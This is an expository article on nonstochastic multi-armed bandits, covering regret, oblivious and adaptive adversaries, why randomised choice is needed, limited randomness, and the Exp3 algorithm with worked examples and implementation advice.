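# Nonstochastic multi-armed bandits: how randomised choice limits regret against arbitrary rewards

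## The problem: repeated choice when rewards follow no known law

A multi-armed bandit problem models repeated choice under limited information. Over a horizon of T rounds, a player tries to collect a large total reward by picking one of K options, called arms, in each round. The player sees the reward from the chosen arm and learns nothing about the others. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, which takes players' money in the long run, as Lai and Robbins (1985) explain in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*. The same problem arises wherever someone must learn while acting, such as when a doctor chooses among treatments of unknown merit for the next patient, or a website chooses an advertisement for the next visitor.

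The classical theory assumes that each arm has its own fixed probability distribution, from which its rewards are drawn independently. The nonstochastic problem makes no statistical assumptions about the rewards. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, motivate this change with a communication network. A sender must choose one of K routes for each packet and learns only how well the chosen route performed. The routes' performance probably does not follow any stationary distribution. A suitable richer model may be hard to find, and in some domains the rewards depend on one another in ways that no convenient model captures.

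### The protocol

In its basic form the game runs as follows.

1. Before play begins, an adversary writes down a reward between 0 and 1 for every arm in every round.
2. In each round the player draws an arm, using only the arms drawn and the rewards seen so far, and a random device if one helps.
3. The player receives and sees the reward of that arm in that round. The other K − 1 rewards stay hidden for good.

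"Adversary" here means whatever sets the rewards, including things with no intent to harm, such as network traffic. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 for convenience, since the player can shift and rescale any rewards with known bounds. A problem stated in losses can be converted to one about rewards by setting each reward to one minus the loss. The feedback in step 3, usually called bandit feedback, makes this a bandit problem. In the easier "full information" game, the player sees all K rewards after each round.

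The numerical examples throughout use K = 10 arms and T = 100,000 rounds, as in choosing one of ten routes for each of a hundred thousand packets. The adversary's table then has a million entries, and the player sees only the tenth that their choices reveal.

### Regret

Total reward cannot serve as a standard for judging strategies when the table is arbitrary. Every player earns 0 if all the entries are 0, and 100,000 if they are all 1. Every strategy therefore has a worst-case total of 0, so worst-case totals cannot distinguish a good strategy from a bad one. Averaging over tables could, but it requires an assumption about how likely each table is, which is the kind of assumption the problem is meant to avoid.

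The benchmark must therefore depend on the table of rewards. The total from picking the best arm in every round is too demanding. Suppose that in each of 100,000 rounds one of the ten arms, chosen at random, pays 1 and the rest pay 0. Any player expects to earn 10,000, while the best sequence of arms earns 100,000, and this shortfall grows in proportion to T. (Sequences that change arms only occasionally are a different case, covered in a later section.) The best *single* arm on the same table earns only a little over 10,000, which a player might hope to match.

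Regret is the shortfall against that single arm. Write xᵢ(t) for the reward of arm i in round t, and G for the player's total reward. Then

regret = maxᵢ Σₜ xᵢ(t) − G.

Auer and colleagues call this "weak regret" to distinguish it from regret against sequences that switch between arms. A table with two arms and four rounds shows how it works.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
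| Arm A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Arm B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A player who draws A, A, B, B earns 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2. The best fixed arm is A, which earns 3, so the regret is 1. A player who happened to draw A, B, A, A would earn 4 and have a regret of −1, because a sequence that switches arms can earn more than any fixed arm. The first player received one 1 and one 0 from each arm, so the arms look identical to that player. The player therefore cannot tell that A was better or work out the regret, which is used only to analyse the strategy.

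Regret also measures performance only relative to the best single arm. If all ten routes are bad all day, a sender can have zero regret and still do badly. A regret bound limits how much the player loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. In the running example, a regret of 1,000 is an average loss of one hundredth of a unit per round. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

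### Which average, and against which adversary

The player in this theory draws arms at random, because an adversary who knows a deterministic rule can work out its choices in advance and put the rewards elsewhere. Regret then varies from run to run, and at least three quantities go by the name:

- Realised regret is the regret on one actual run.
- Expected regret is its average over the player's random draws and any randomness of the adversary: E[maxᵢ Σₜ xᵢ(t) − G].
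- Pseudo-regret takes the average first and the maximum second: maxᵢ E[Σₜ xᵢ(t) − G]. It is the largest expected shortfall against any one arm that a critic names before play.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, point out that pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret. Expected regret compares the player with the best arm chosen after all the rewards are known, whereas pseudo-regret uses an arm fixed beforehand.

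Whether the difference matters depends on the adversary. An oblivious adversary fixes all rewards before play begins, possibly with full knowledge of the player's algorithm. An adaptive adversary may set the rewards of round t based on the arms drawn in rounds 1 to t − 1, but not on the arm drawn in round t.

Suppose a deliberately bad player has two arms, A and B, and four rounds. The player chooses an arm by tossing a fair coin in round 1 and keeps it to the end. An oblivious adversary sets B's reward to 1 in rounds 2, 3 and 4, and every other reward to 0. The realised regret is 0 if the player gets B and 3 if the player gets A, so the expected regret is 1.5. The pseudo-regret is also 1.5, because B is the best arm on every run and the comparison is therefore the same whether the best arm is chosen before or after the run.

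An adaptive adversary can give both arms a reward of 0 in round 1, then give 1 in every later round to the arm the player did not draw in round 1 and 0 to the other. The player's total reward is 0 on every run and the neglected arm's is 3, so the realised regret is always 3 and the expected regret is also 3. Pseudo-regret, however, compares the player with an arm fixed in advance, which is the neglected one only half the time, so it is just 1.5. Over 100,000 rounds, the expected regret is 99,999 and the pseudo-regret is about 50,000. A bound on pseudo-regret is therefore a weaker guarantee against an adaptive adversary than it looks.

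In the same example, the player has a regret of 3 for not having played the other arm, but that arm would have given no reward if the player had chosen it from the start. Against an adaptive adversary, regret can therefore compare the player with a total that nobody could have collected by playing that arm throughout. Policy regret, which comes later, corrects this by counting how the rewards would have changed. The problem does not arise with an oblivious adversary, which sets the rewards in advance, so the player could have collected the best arm's total by playing it every time.

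### The stochastic bandit and the logarithm of T

*Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) introduced the classical problem, which is how to choose between two coins of unknown bias on each toss when every head pays a dollar. A simple rule is to keep the coin after a head and switch after a tail. Robbins calculated that in the long run this rule earns at most about 17 cents per toss less than always using the better coin, while a player who ignores the results can earn as much as 50 cents less. He then gave a rule whose loss per toss tends to zero for every pair of coins. The player tosses the coin with the better average so far, except on a sparse set of rounds, fixed in advance, that are reserved for trying each coin.

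Three decades later Lai and Robbins found out how fast the loss can vanish. Their regret is T times the mean of the best arm, minus the player's expected total, which in the present vocabulary is pseudo-regret. Consider any rule that does reasonably well on every set of distributions, in the sense that its regret always grows more slowly than any power of T. They proved that as T grows, the regret of such a rule is at least about

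(Σⱼ Δⱼ / Iⱼ) · ln T,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms, Δⱼ is the gap between the best mean and the mean of arm j, and Iⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one pull of arm j tells the player about whether it might be the best arm after all. They also constructed rules that attain this rate. For ten coins, nine of them fair and one that lands heads 60% of the time, the formula gives roughly 44 ln T. That is about 510 at T = 100,000, and only about twice as much at T = 10 billion.

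The best worst-case regret guarantees for the nonstochastic problem are of order √(KT), which is far larger than a logarithm when T is large. Auer and colleagues attribute the gap to the order of the quantifiers, not to the rewards being chosen by an adversary. Lai and Robbins fix the distributions and then let T go to infinity, whereas a nonstochastic guarantee fixes T first and must then hold for every assignment of rewards, including rewards drawn from distributions chosen with that T in mind.

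If the good coin in the running case lands heads with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6, and the other nine stay fair, its edge is only 0.01. Telling an edge of ε from luck takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses per coin, here 10,000, so checking all ten coins would take about 100,000 tosses, the entire game. The player may well reach the end without knowing which coin was better, and a player who never found it would lose 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000, which is exactly √(KT). The logarithmic formula gives about 5,200 for these coins, more than the whole amount at stake, because it describes the limit of much longer games. If T grows, the adversary can shrink the edge to match, so the game never becomes long enough for that formula to apply.

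Auer and colleagues proved that for any algorithm and any T, there are K reward distributions on which the algorithm's expected regret is at least a constant times √(KT). The rewards in these distributions are ordinary independent coin tosses. The result also bears on a question Robbins left open in 1952, about the smallest worst-case loss for a *fixed* number of tosses.

A second source of confusion is that the two literatures do not always measure the same regret. If all ten coins are fair, every arm has the same mean, so every player's pseudo-regret is zero. But over 100,000 rounds the luckiest coin will finish about 240 heads above the average of 50,000, so every player's expected regret is about 240. This regret grows like √T, and no strategy can reduce it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use pseudo-regret for stochastic bandits partly for this reason. A logarithmic bound can be fairly compared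 with a square-root bound only when both apply to the same kind of regret.

### From repeated games to the rigged casino

The nonstochastic problem came from the theory of repeated games, where an opponent's moves need not follow a fixed distribution, rather than from the statistics of coins and treatments. David Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) concerns games whose payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single one. If the list holds the player's average regret against each arm, a strategy that drives every entry towards zero or below has vanishing regret per round. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) use Blackwell's theorem to derive such a strategy, which needs full information.

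James Hannan reached a similar goal in 1957 for a player who knows the payoff matrix and sees the opponent's moves. He did this by having the player respond to a smoothed record of the opponent's past moves. In *A Conversation with James Hannan*, Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) suggest that his cryptic style and notation may have been why few people noticed the work, and they date its rediscovery by computer scientists to the 1990s. Game theorists now call a strategy Hannan-consistent if its regret per round tends to zero with probability one.

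In 1968, Alfredo Baños took the step to bandit feedback by studying players who do not know the game and see only their own payoffs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi observe that this is exactly the adversarial bandit problem with an adaptive adversary, though for a long time nobody made the connection. Nimrod Megiddo also studied unknown games in *On repeated games with incomplete information played by non-Bayesian players* (1980). Both men gave strategies whose average payoff converges to the value of the game, which is the most that a player who knew the rules could guarantee. But convergence in the limit does not ensure good results over a fixed number of rounds, such as sending 100,000 packets, and both strategies were extremely inefficient.

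Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995) took that view. *Gambling in a rigged casino* joined the two traditions by keeping the statisticians' slot machines but letting an adversary set the payoffs. Its algorithm, Exp3, has a regret bound of order T^(2/3) (K ln K)^(1/3) that holds at every finite T. The 2002 journal version improved the order to √(TK ln K). Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound for the running example from about 6,100 to about 1,500.

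## Why the choice has to be random

No deterministic rule can guarantee regret close to Exp3's bound of about 1,500 in the running example. For every such rule, some table of rewards makes its regret at least 90,000 out of a possible 100,000, and the proof is short.

### Every deterministic rule has a ruinous table

Under a deterministic rule, the arms played and the rewards seen so far determine the next arm. An adversary who knows the rule can therefore predict that arm in every round, and give it a reward of 0 and every other arm a reward of 1.

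The player earns nothing at all. Write Nᵢ for the number of rounds in which the player chooses arm i. Arm i pays 0 in exactly those rounds and 1 in all the others, so its total is T − Nᵢ. The K counts add up to T, so at least one of them is no larger than T/K, and the arm with that count earns at least T − T/K. Hence

regret ≥ T(1 − 1/K),

which is 90,000 for ten arms and 100,000 rounds.

This adversary can fill in the whole reward table before play begins, even though it seems to react to the player. Since the player only ever sees zeros, the adversary can run the player's rule in advance on 100,000 zeros, note which arm it picks each time, and set the rewards accordingly. An oblivious adversary is therefore enough. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi remark that the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries is meaningful only when the player randomises.

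Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Online Convex Optimization and No-Regret Learning*, call this Cover's impossibility result, after the information theorist Thomas Cover. They state it as a regret of at least T/2, which matches the formula above for two arms. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also get T/2, but from a table in which only one arm has a reward of 1 in each round and the rest have 0. The rewarded arm is arm 2 if the player is about to choose arm 1, and arm 1 otherwise. The player again earns 0, while the rewards of arms 1 and 2 add up to T, so at least one of these arms has a total of T/2 or more.

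The same bound would hold without bandit feedback, because a deterministic player who saw all ten rewards after every round would be just as predictable.

### Two sensible rules, traced

Follow-the-leader plays the arm with the best average reward so far. It can fail even when the rewards are ordinary coin tosses, because it may never replay a good arm that starts badly.

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, repairs this by adding a bonus to the average of any arm that the player has neglected. In round t the player chooses the arm with the highest value of

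average reward + √(α ln t / 2n),

where n is the number of times the player has tried that arm and α is a constant above 2. With α = 3, after 1,000 rounds, an arm with 50 plays gets a bonus of about 0.46 and an arm with 500 plays gets about 0.14. The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its true mean. If an arm's high score is a mistake, a few more plays bring it down. On stochastic rewards UCB has a pseudo-regret of order ln T, so it is a very good rule for the problem it was designed for.

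We now run each rule on the reward table that is worst for it. Both rules start by trying every arm once and break ties in favour of the lowest-numbered arm.

| | Follow-the-leader | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 10 | Arms 1 to 10 in turn, all paying 0 | Arms 1 to 10 in turn, all paying 0 |
| Round 11 | Arm 1, pays 0 | Arm 1, pays 0 |
| Round 12 | Arm 1, pays 0 | Arm 2, pays 0 |
| Round 13 | Arm 1, pays 0 | Arm 3, pays 0 |
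| Plays of each arm by the end | Arm 1: 99,991; the others: 1 each | 10,000 each |
| Total of the best arm | 99,999 | 90,000 |
| Regret | 99,999 | 90,000 |

After ten rounds every average is 0. Follow-the-leader breaks the tie by playing arm 1, gets another 0, and so keeps playing arm 1 for the rest of the game. UCB adds an exploration bonus to each average. With all the averages equal, it plays the arm with the largest bonus, which is the one with the fewest plays, so it cycles through the ten arms for the rest of the game. Because this spreads the plays evenly, UCB meets the lower bound exactly.

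The table on which UCB does badly is a simple repeating pattern. Arm 3, for instance, gives a reward of 0 in rounds 3, 13, 23 and so on, and 1 in all other rounds. Nobody designs network traffic to defeat one particular sender, so such a table would arise there only by coincidence, but a guarantee for every table has to cover it.

Making the rule more complicated does not help either, because the proof assumes only that the rule is deterministic. For example, a player could choose arms by the successive digits of π, which look random, but an adversary who knows the rule can compute the same digits.

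### What a random draw changes

Suppose the player instead draws arm i with probability pᵢ(t) in round t. The adversary may know all ten probabilities, but must set the rewards without knowing which arm will come up. The player's expected reward in that round is

Σᵢ pᵢ(t) xᵢ(t).

If the adversary gives a reward of 0 to the arm the player is most likely to choose and 1 to every other arm, the player's expected reward is one minus the probability of choosing that arm. With ten arms, this is 0.9 if the player chooses uniformly at random, but only 0.01 if the player chooses one arm with probability 0.99.

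On the table where UCB's regret is 90,000, a player who picks arms uniformly at random expects to earn 0.9 × 100,000 = 90,000. Every fixed arm also earns 90,000, so the player's expected regret is 0. The player learns nothing about the arms and does better than UCB only because its choices are unpredictable.

The children's game of matching pennies isolates this effect. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. A player who chooses by fair coin toss has an expected score of exactly zero against every opponent, however skilled. The toss guarantees only this average. Against an opponent who always shows heads, the tosser still averages zero, although a player who noticed the pattern could win every round. The actual score also varies from run to run, and over 100,000 rounds it will typically end some 300 points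 above or below zero.

Low regret asks for more than this. If the opponent always shows heads, then "heads" is an excellent arm for the player who wants to match, and tossing a coin forgoes half of what it pays. The same thing happens with ten arms. On the table where one arm always pays 1 and the others always pay 0, the uniform player expects 10,000 and the best arm earns 100,000. The regret is 90,000, no better than the guarantee for UCB. (Whether someone with definite beliefs about the rewards should ever randomise is a separate dispute, which comes near the end.)

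So the player has to shift probability towards arms that have done well, but not so much or so fast that the choice becomes predictable again. Exp3 is one way to do this, and it also uses the random draw to help estimate the rewards that the player does not see.

### What the adversary must not see

An adaptive adversary may know the player's current probabilities, but it may not use the current draw to set the rewards. Harvey (2018) notes in *Machine Learning Theory Lecture 16* that the adversary can know the probabilities in the full-information game, where the earlier costs determine them. Limiting regret in the bandit game also depends on hiding the current draw. An adversary who sees the draw before setting the rewards can give 0 to the drawn arm and 1 to the others. The counting argument then applies unchanged, and the regret is at least T(1 − 1/K) on every run, whatever probabilities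 the player chose.

If the adversary sees the draw in only some rounds, the regret it can force grows in proportion to the number of those rounds. Suppose it sees the draw in 1,000 of the 100,000 rounds. In those rounds it gives the drawn arm a reward of 0 and the other nine arms a reward of 1, and in the rest it gives all ten arms equal rewards. Some arm is drawn at most 100 times in the 1,000 leaked rounds, so that arm's total reward exceeds the player's by at least 900. Leaking one round in a hundred can therefore add about as much regret as the √(KT) = 1,000 that a good algorithm incurs without any leak.

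### The price of determinism in classification

Deterministic learners can also make many more mistakes than randomised ones in a related problem, where a learner must label a stream of items and is told only whether each guess is right. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) compares the lowest worst-case number of mistakes achievable with and without randomness, assuming that some labelling function from a known class is always right. If the learner is told the correct label every time, the number is at most twice as high without randomness. With right-or-wrong feedback and k labels, it can be higher by a factor of order k, but never by more than order k log k. In one of the paper's examples, every item has the same unknown label from 1 to 100, except for up to 100 items labelled 0. An adversary can force any deterministic learner to make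 10,000 mistakes, whereas a randomised learner can keep its expected number to at most 400.

### How good the random source has to be

The standard proofs assume a fresh, independent draw in every round. Real programs mostly use a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. Once the seed is fixed, the player follows a deterministic rule, so an adversary who knows the seed can write the reward table that gives this rule high regret. Without the seed, the adversary faces a rule picked at random from a large but finite collection.

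Against an opponent with unlimited computing power who watches the moves, the collection is never large enough. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) proved in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if a player has only (1 − γ)n random bits for n rounds of matching pennies, some deterministic opponent wins at least γ points per round on average. The opponent lists every seed the player might have and works out the next move each would produce. In each round the opponent bets on the move that most of the remaining seeds produce, then crosses out the seeds that don't match the player's actual move. If the seeds split evenly, the opponent gains nothing on average but halves the list; otherwise, the bet is favourable. The proof shows that the sum of points won and halvings of the list grows by at least one per round in expectation.

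A 128-bit seed allows only 128 halvings. Over 100,000 rounds the player can therefore expect to win at most 64 of them.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended the result to every repeated two-player zero-sum game in which the players need to randomise. Equilibrium play in these games needs a number of random bits proportional to the number of rounds.

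In practice, no opponent can go through all 2¹²⁸ seeds. Budinich and Fortnow showed that when both players are limited to practical amounts of computation, short seeds are enough for an approximate equilibrium if and only if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Much of cryptography assumes that they exist, though nobody has proved it. Hubáček and colleagues found that if they do not exist, an efficient opponent can reconstruct enough of the player's hidden randomness to gain a real advantage, but left open how large that advantage can be.

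An oblivious adversary has a harder task because it fixes the table in advance, never sees a move and so cannot rule out any seeds. A very short seed can be enough against it. *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses one in an algorithm where two cooperating players share one random bit per round. The paper replaces the T shared bits with a seed whose length is of order log T, stretched by a fixed map. This adds at most 2 to the expected regret. The adversary may know the map, but not the seed.

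The argument works by counting the possible reward tables, of which there are 2^(KT) when rewards are 0 or 1. For each table and each threshold, the map should make the chance that regret exceeds the threshold at most 1/T higher than with true coin tosses. Together, T such errors add at most 1 to the expected regret, and rounding regret to whole numbers adds at most 1 more. (The paper uses unit intervals of regret instead of thresholds, but thresholds make the sum correct.) By Hoeffding's inequality, a map chosen at random is very likely to meet all these conditions at once if the seed is long enough, and the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of conditions. For the running case, the calculation gives a seed of about 52 bits.

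Bubeck and colleagues made the argument for the players' shared bits, not for Exp3. The counting doesn't depend on there being two players, so it should also apply to a single player who draws arms from a finite string of bits. A larger, practical limitation is that a typical map of this kind is a lookup table with 2⁵² entries and no usable description. The result therefore shows that short seeds can suffice, but not that any generator a programmer would actually use is good enough.

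Good randomness is easy to get in practice. Drawing uniformly among ten arms 100,000 times takes about 330,000 random bits, or 40 kilobytes. A cryptographic generator with a fresh, secret seed is a reasonable default when something may be reacting to the player's choices. Otherwise, an ordinary simulation generator is probably fine. Choosing arms by hand is not a good substitute, because people are bad at producing random-looking sequences.

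Several signs suggest that the randomness has leaked or that the player is reusing it:

- The program picks the same sequence of arms after every restart, at least until the rewards differ. The usual cause is a seed written into the code.
- Separate players who should be independent move in step, because they copied one configuration file, seed included.
- An opponent guesses the player's moves more often than the probabilities allow. In 100,000 rounds of matching pennies against a fair coin, 50,500 correct guesses would already be more than three standard deviations above the expected 50,000.
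- Records kept by someone who can see all the arms show that an arm pays less when the player draws it than in other rounds with the same probabilities. Without a leak, the two averages should agree up to chance. The player cannot run this check alone, since bandit feedback hides the second average.
- The system stores or announces the chosen arm before the rewards are final. This is worth fixing even if nobody seems to have taken advantage of it.

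## Running Exp3 step by step

Exp3 takes about a dozen lines of code, most of which come from Hedge, an older algorithm for an easier problem in which the player sees the rewards of all the arms after each round. Freund and Schapire (1997) designed Hedge in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*.

### Hedge and the missing rewards

Freund and Schapire describe a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let friends place the bets, giving more money to the friends who have done well. Hedge does this with one weight per arm, starting at 1. In each round the player draws an arm with probability proportional to its weight, sees every reward, and multiplies the weight of each arm i by exp(η xᵢ(t)), where η is the learning rate. (The original version uses losses, which gives the same probabilities.)

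An arm's weight is therefore e raised to the power of η times its total reward so far, so a lead of a given size always multiplies the odds by the same factor. With η = 0.01, an arm that is 100 ahead of another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one that is 500 ahead is 148 times as likely. Probabilities proportional to the totals themselves would respond too weakly. If one arm always paid 0.6 and another always paid 0.5, the player would end up choosing the better arm only 6 times in 11, and over 100,000 rounds would earn about 4,500 less than by always choosing it. Always choosing the arm with the highest total would be follow-the-leader again, which is deterministic.

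With a suitable learning rate, Hedge's expected regret is at most √(2T ln K) + ln K. This bound is about 680 for 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, and only about twice that for 10,000 arms.

A player with bandit feedback cannot carry out Hedge's update, because it needs the rewards of all K arms and the player sees only one. Adding the observed reward to the drawn arm's total and leaving the others unchanged would make each total depend on how often the player draws the arm as well as on how large its rewards are. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, arm B always gives 0.6, and A currently has probability 0.9. A's total grows by 0.45 per round on average and B's by only 0.06, so the total favours the worse arm.

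Another approach is to keep exploration separate. *Multiarmed Bandit in the Adversarial Model* (Mansour and Vardi, 2011) divides the game into blocks, and in each block the player tries every arm once, at a random time. In the other rounds, the player draws an arm from Hedge's latest probabilities. Hedge receives the trial results at the end of the block as if they were the rewards of a single round. This limits regret, but the trials use up many rounds, and the regret bound is of order T^(2/3). In the running case, the paper's formula gives blocks of about 163 rounds, so the trials take about 6,100 of the 100,000 rounds. Exp3 doesn't need separate trials because it learns from every round.

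### The importance-weighted estimate

The repair is to divide the observed reward by the probability of having drawn that arm:

x̂ᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t) / pᵢ(t) if the player drew arm i, and 0 otherwise.

Given everything that happened before round t, the average of this estimate over the current draw is

E[x̂ᵢ(t)] = pᵢ(t) · xᵢ(t)/pᵢ(t) + (1 − pᵢ(t)) · 0
= xᵢ(t).

So the estimate is unbiased for every arm, including the ones the player did not draw, as long as pᵢ(t) is above zero and the reward does not depend on the current draw. In the example with arms A and B, A's estimate is about 0.56 nine times in ten and B's is 6 one time in ten. These average to the true rewards, 0.5 and 0.6, so B now gains on A.

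Randomisation makes the player unpredictable. It also lets the player estimate the rewards of arms it didn't choose, using the known probability of choosing each arm. A deterministic player chooses each arm with probability 0 or 1, so it has no such estimate for the arms it leaves out.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one round. Its variance is xᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ, which is close to 1/pᵢ when the reward is 1 and pᵢ is small. If an arm's reward is always 1 and its probability is 0.01, its estimate is 100 in about one round in a hundred and 0 in the rest. These errors partly cancel over many rounds. After 10,000 such rounds, the true total is 10,000 and the estimated total is typically off by about 1,000.

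The player seldom draws the arms with the noisiest estimates, which limits how much that noise adds to the regret. If we weight each arm's expected squared estimate by its probability, the sum is Σᵢ pᵢ · xᵢ²/pᵢ = Σᵢ xᵢ², which is at most K. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) shows that an analysis using only the largest possible estimate gives a regret bound of order T^(2/3), while one using the weighted sum gives a bound of order √T.

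Hedge can use these estimates because its guarantee does not assume that rewards are drawn from any probability distribution. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that even if the true rewards are independent draws from fixed distributions, the estimates are not, because they depend on probabilities that change with earlier draws. A full-information method whose guarantee requires independent rewards would therefore have no guarantee here, even on a stochastic bandit.

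### The algorithm in full

The 2002 version of Exp3, whose name stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", has a single parameter γ, above 0 and at most 1. Every weight wᵢ starts at 1. In each round the player does the following:

1. Compute the probabilities pᵢ = (1 − γ) · wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ + γ/K.
2. Draw an arm from these probabilities.
3. Receive that arm's reward, a number between 0 and 1.
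4. Set x̂ᵢ to the reward divided by pᵢ for the drawn arm, and to 0 for every other arm.
5. Multiply each weight wᵢ by exp(γ x̂ᵢ / K).

The learning rate is thus γ/K. An estimate of 0 multiplies a weight by 1, so only the drawn arm's weight changes.

Most of these steps prevent a familiar failure. Without weights, the player would keep drawing every arm with equal probability. If the player always took the most likely arm instead of drawing at random, its choices would be predictable. Without the division in step 4, a bad arm can keep a higher weight than better arms just because the player draws it often.

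The uniform share γ/K in step 1 keeps every probability at or above γ/K, so no estimate can exceed K/γ and no weight can grow by more than a factor of e in one round. With ten arms and γ = 0.01, every arm keeps a probability of at least 0.001. Without the uniform share, an arm's probability might fall to 0.0001. If the player then drew that arm and received a reward of 1, the estimate would be 10,000 and the weight would grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, raising the arm's probability to about 0.69.

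Auer and colleagues give a second reason, which is that an arm may start badly and improve later, and a player who has stopped drawing it would never find out. The price of the uniform share is that the player chooses blindly in a fraction γ of the rounds, here about 1,000 of them. (The next section deals with how to choose γ.)

Many later versions drop the uniform share and work with losses. The player divides the drawn arm's loss by the probability of drawing that arm, then multiplies the arm's weight by e^(−η × result). A draw can then only shrink the arm's weight, so drawing an unlikely arm once cannot make it the most likely. Slivkins uses this method to get a regret bound of order √(KT ln K) without uniform exploration. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) achieves the same effect for rewards between 0 and B by first subtracting B from each reward.

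The difference comes from an inequality in the proof. Auer and colleagues use eˣ ≤ 1 + x + (e − 2)x², which holds only for x ≤ 1, so they have to cap the estimates. For x ≤ 0, the inequality eˣ ≤ 1 + x + x²/2 holds however large the estimate is.

### Two rounds by hand

This example uses K = 3 arms and γ = 0.3, so the learning rate γ/K is 0.1. A long game would use a much smaller γ, but a large one makes the changes visible. In round 1 the player draws arm 2 and receives a reward of 0.8. In round 2 the player draws arm 1 and receives a reward of 0.5.

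| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability in round 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Estimate from round 1 | 0 | 0.8 ÷ 0.333 = 2.4 | 0 |
| Weight before round 2 | 1 | e^0.24 = 1.271 | 1 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0.314 | 0.372 | 0.314 |
| Estimate from round 2 | 0.5 ÷ 0.314 = 1.592 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight before round 3 | e^0.159 = 1.173 | 1.271 | 1 |
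| Probability in round 3 | 0.338 | 0.358 | 0.303 |

Arm 2's probability in round 2, for instance, is 0.7 × 1.271/3.271 + 0.1 = 0.372.

Arm 3's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.303, although the player has never tried it, because the other two arms have collected positive estimates and it has not. If arm 3 is a good arm, its probability will recover when the player draws it, because its reward will then count for more than three times its actual value.

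The loss version would have lowered arm 2's probability after round 1 instead of raising it. A reward of 0.8 is a loss of 0.2 and an estimated loss of 0.6, so the weight falls to e^(−0.06), or 0.942, and with the same uniform share the probability drops to 0.324. Over many rounds the two versions still favour the same arms, because the reward version increases a drawn arm's weight more if the arm is good, and the loss version reduces it less.

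### From pseudocode to a program

Real rewards rarely lie between 0 and 1. Auer and colleagues shift and rescale rewards from a known range [a, b], which multiplies the regret bound by b − a. Suppose packet delays run from 20 to 220 milliseconds. Shorter delays are better, so the reward is (220 − delay)/200, and a delay of 70 milliseconds becomes 0.75. A regret of 1,000 is then 200,000 milliseconds in total, or 2 milliseconds per packet. A sender who cautiously assumed a range ten times as wide would get a bound ten times as large in milliseconds.

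The weights can become too large for the computer's number format. With ten arms and γ = 0.1, the logarithm of the weight of an arm that always pays 1 grows by about 0.01 per round. Standard double-precision numbers overflow just above e^709, which this weight would reach after about 71,000 rounds, and the program would then divide infinity by infinity. To prevent this, the program can store the logarithms of the weights and subtract the largest one from all of them before taking exponentials. The largest weight becomes 1, and the probabilities stay the same. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, recommends the equivalent step for losses, subtracting the smallest.

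In a live system, the hardest part is often knowing which probability to divide by. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that makes choices such as which article to show a visitor. The service records each choice with its probability at the time, then adds the reward when it arrives, which may be days later. If it instead looked up the probability when the reward arrived, an arm drawn with probability 1/3 might by then have probability 1/2, and a reward of 0.8 would count as 1.6 instead of 2.4. The service also waits the same length of time before learning from each record, because otherwise choices that earn quick clicks would look better than they are.

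Editors at the news site MSN sometimes lock an article in place, which can override the program's choice. Agarwal and colleagues found that typical systems record only the override. Slivkins notes that the method allows any way of choosing arms, as long as the player can compute the probability of the arm actually played. Suppose a filter replaces arm 3 with arm 1 whenever arm 3 is drawn. In the first round of the worked example, arm 1 would then have probability 2/3, so a reward of 0.5 from it should count as 0.75 instead of 1.5. If the editors fix the choice regardless of the draw, the choice is not random, and leaving that round out for all the arms is probably safest.

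### The cost of a round

Computing K probabilities takes time proportional to K, which is trivial for ten arms but not for a million. Sato and Ito (2025) point out in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* that most of this work is unnecessary, because only one weight changes per round when the learning rate is fixed. They use the loss version without the uniform share.

The simpler method stores the arms' weights in the leaves of a binary tree, where every other node holds the sum of its two children. To draw an arm, the program picks a random number between zero and the total weight and walks down from the top. At each node, it goes left if the number is smaller than the left child's sum. Otherwise it subtracts that sum from the number and goes right. After the reward arrives, the program updates only the sums above the changed weight, which span 20 levels for a million arms.

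The faster method takes constant expected time per round, whatever the number of arms. It uses the alias method, which packs the weights into K bins of equal size with at most two arms in each, so that the program can pick a bin uniformly and then one of its arms. Packing the bins takes time proportional to K, so Sato and Ito do it only once every K rounds. Some weights shrink between packings, so the program accepts a drawn arm with probability equal to its current weight divided by its weight at the last packing, and draws again if it rejects the arm.

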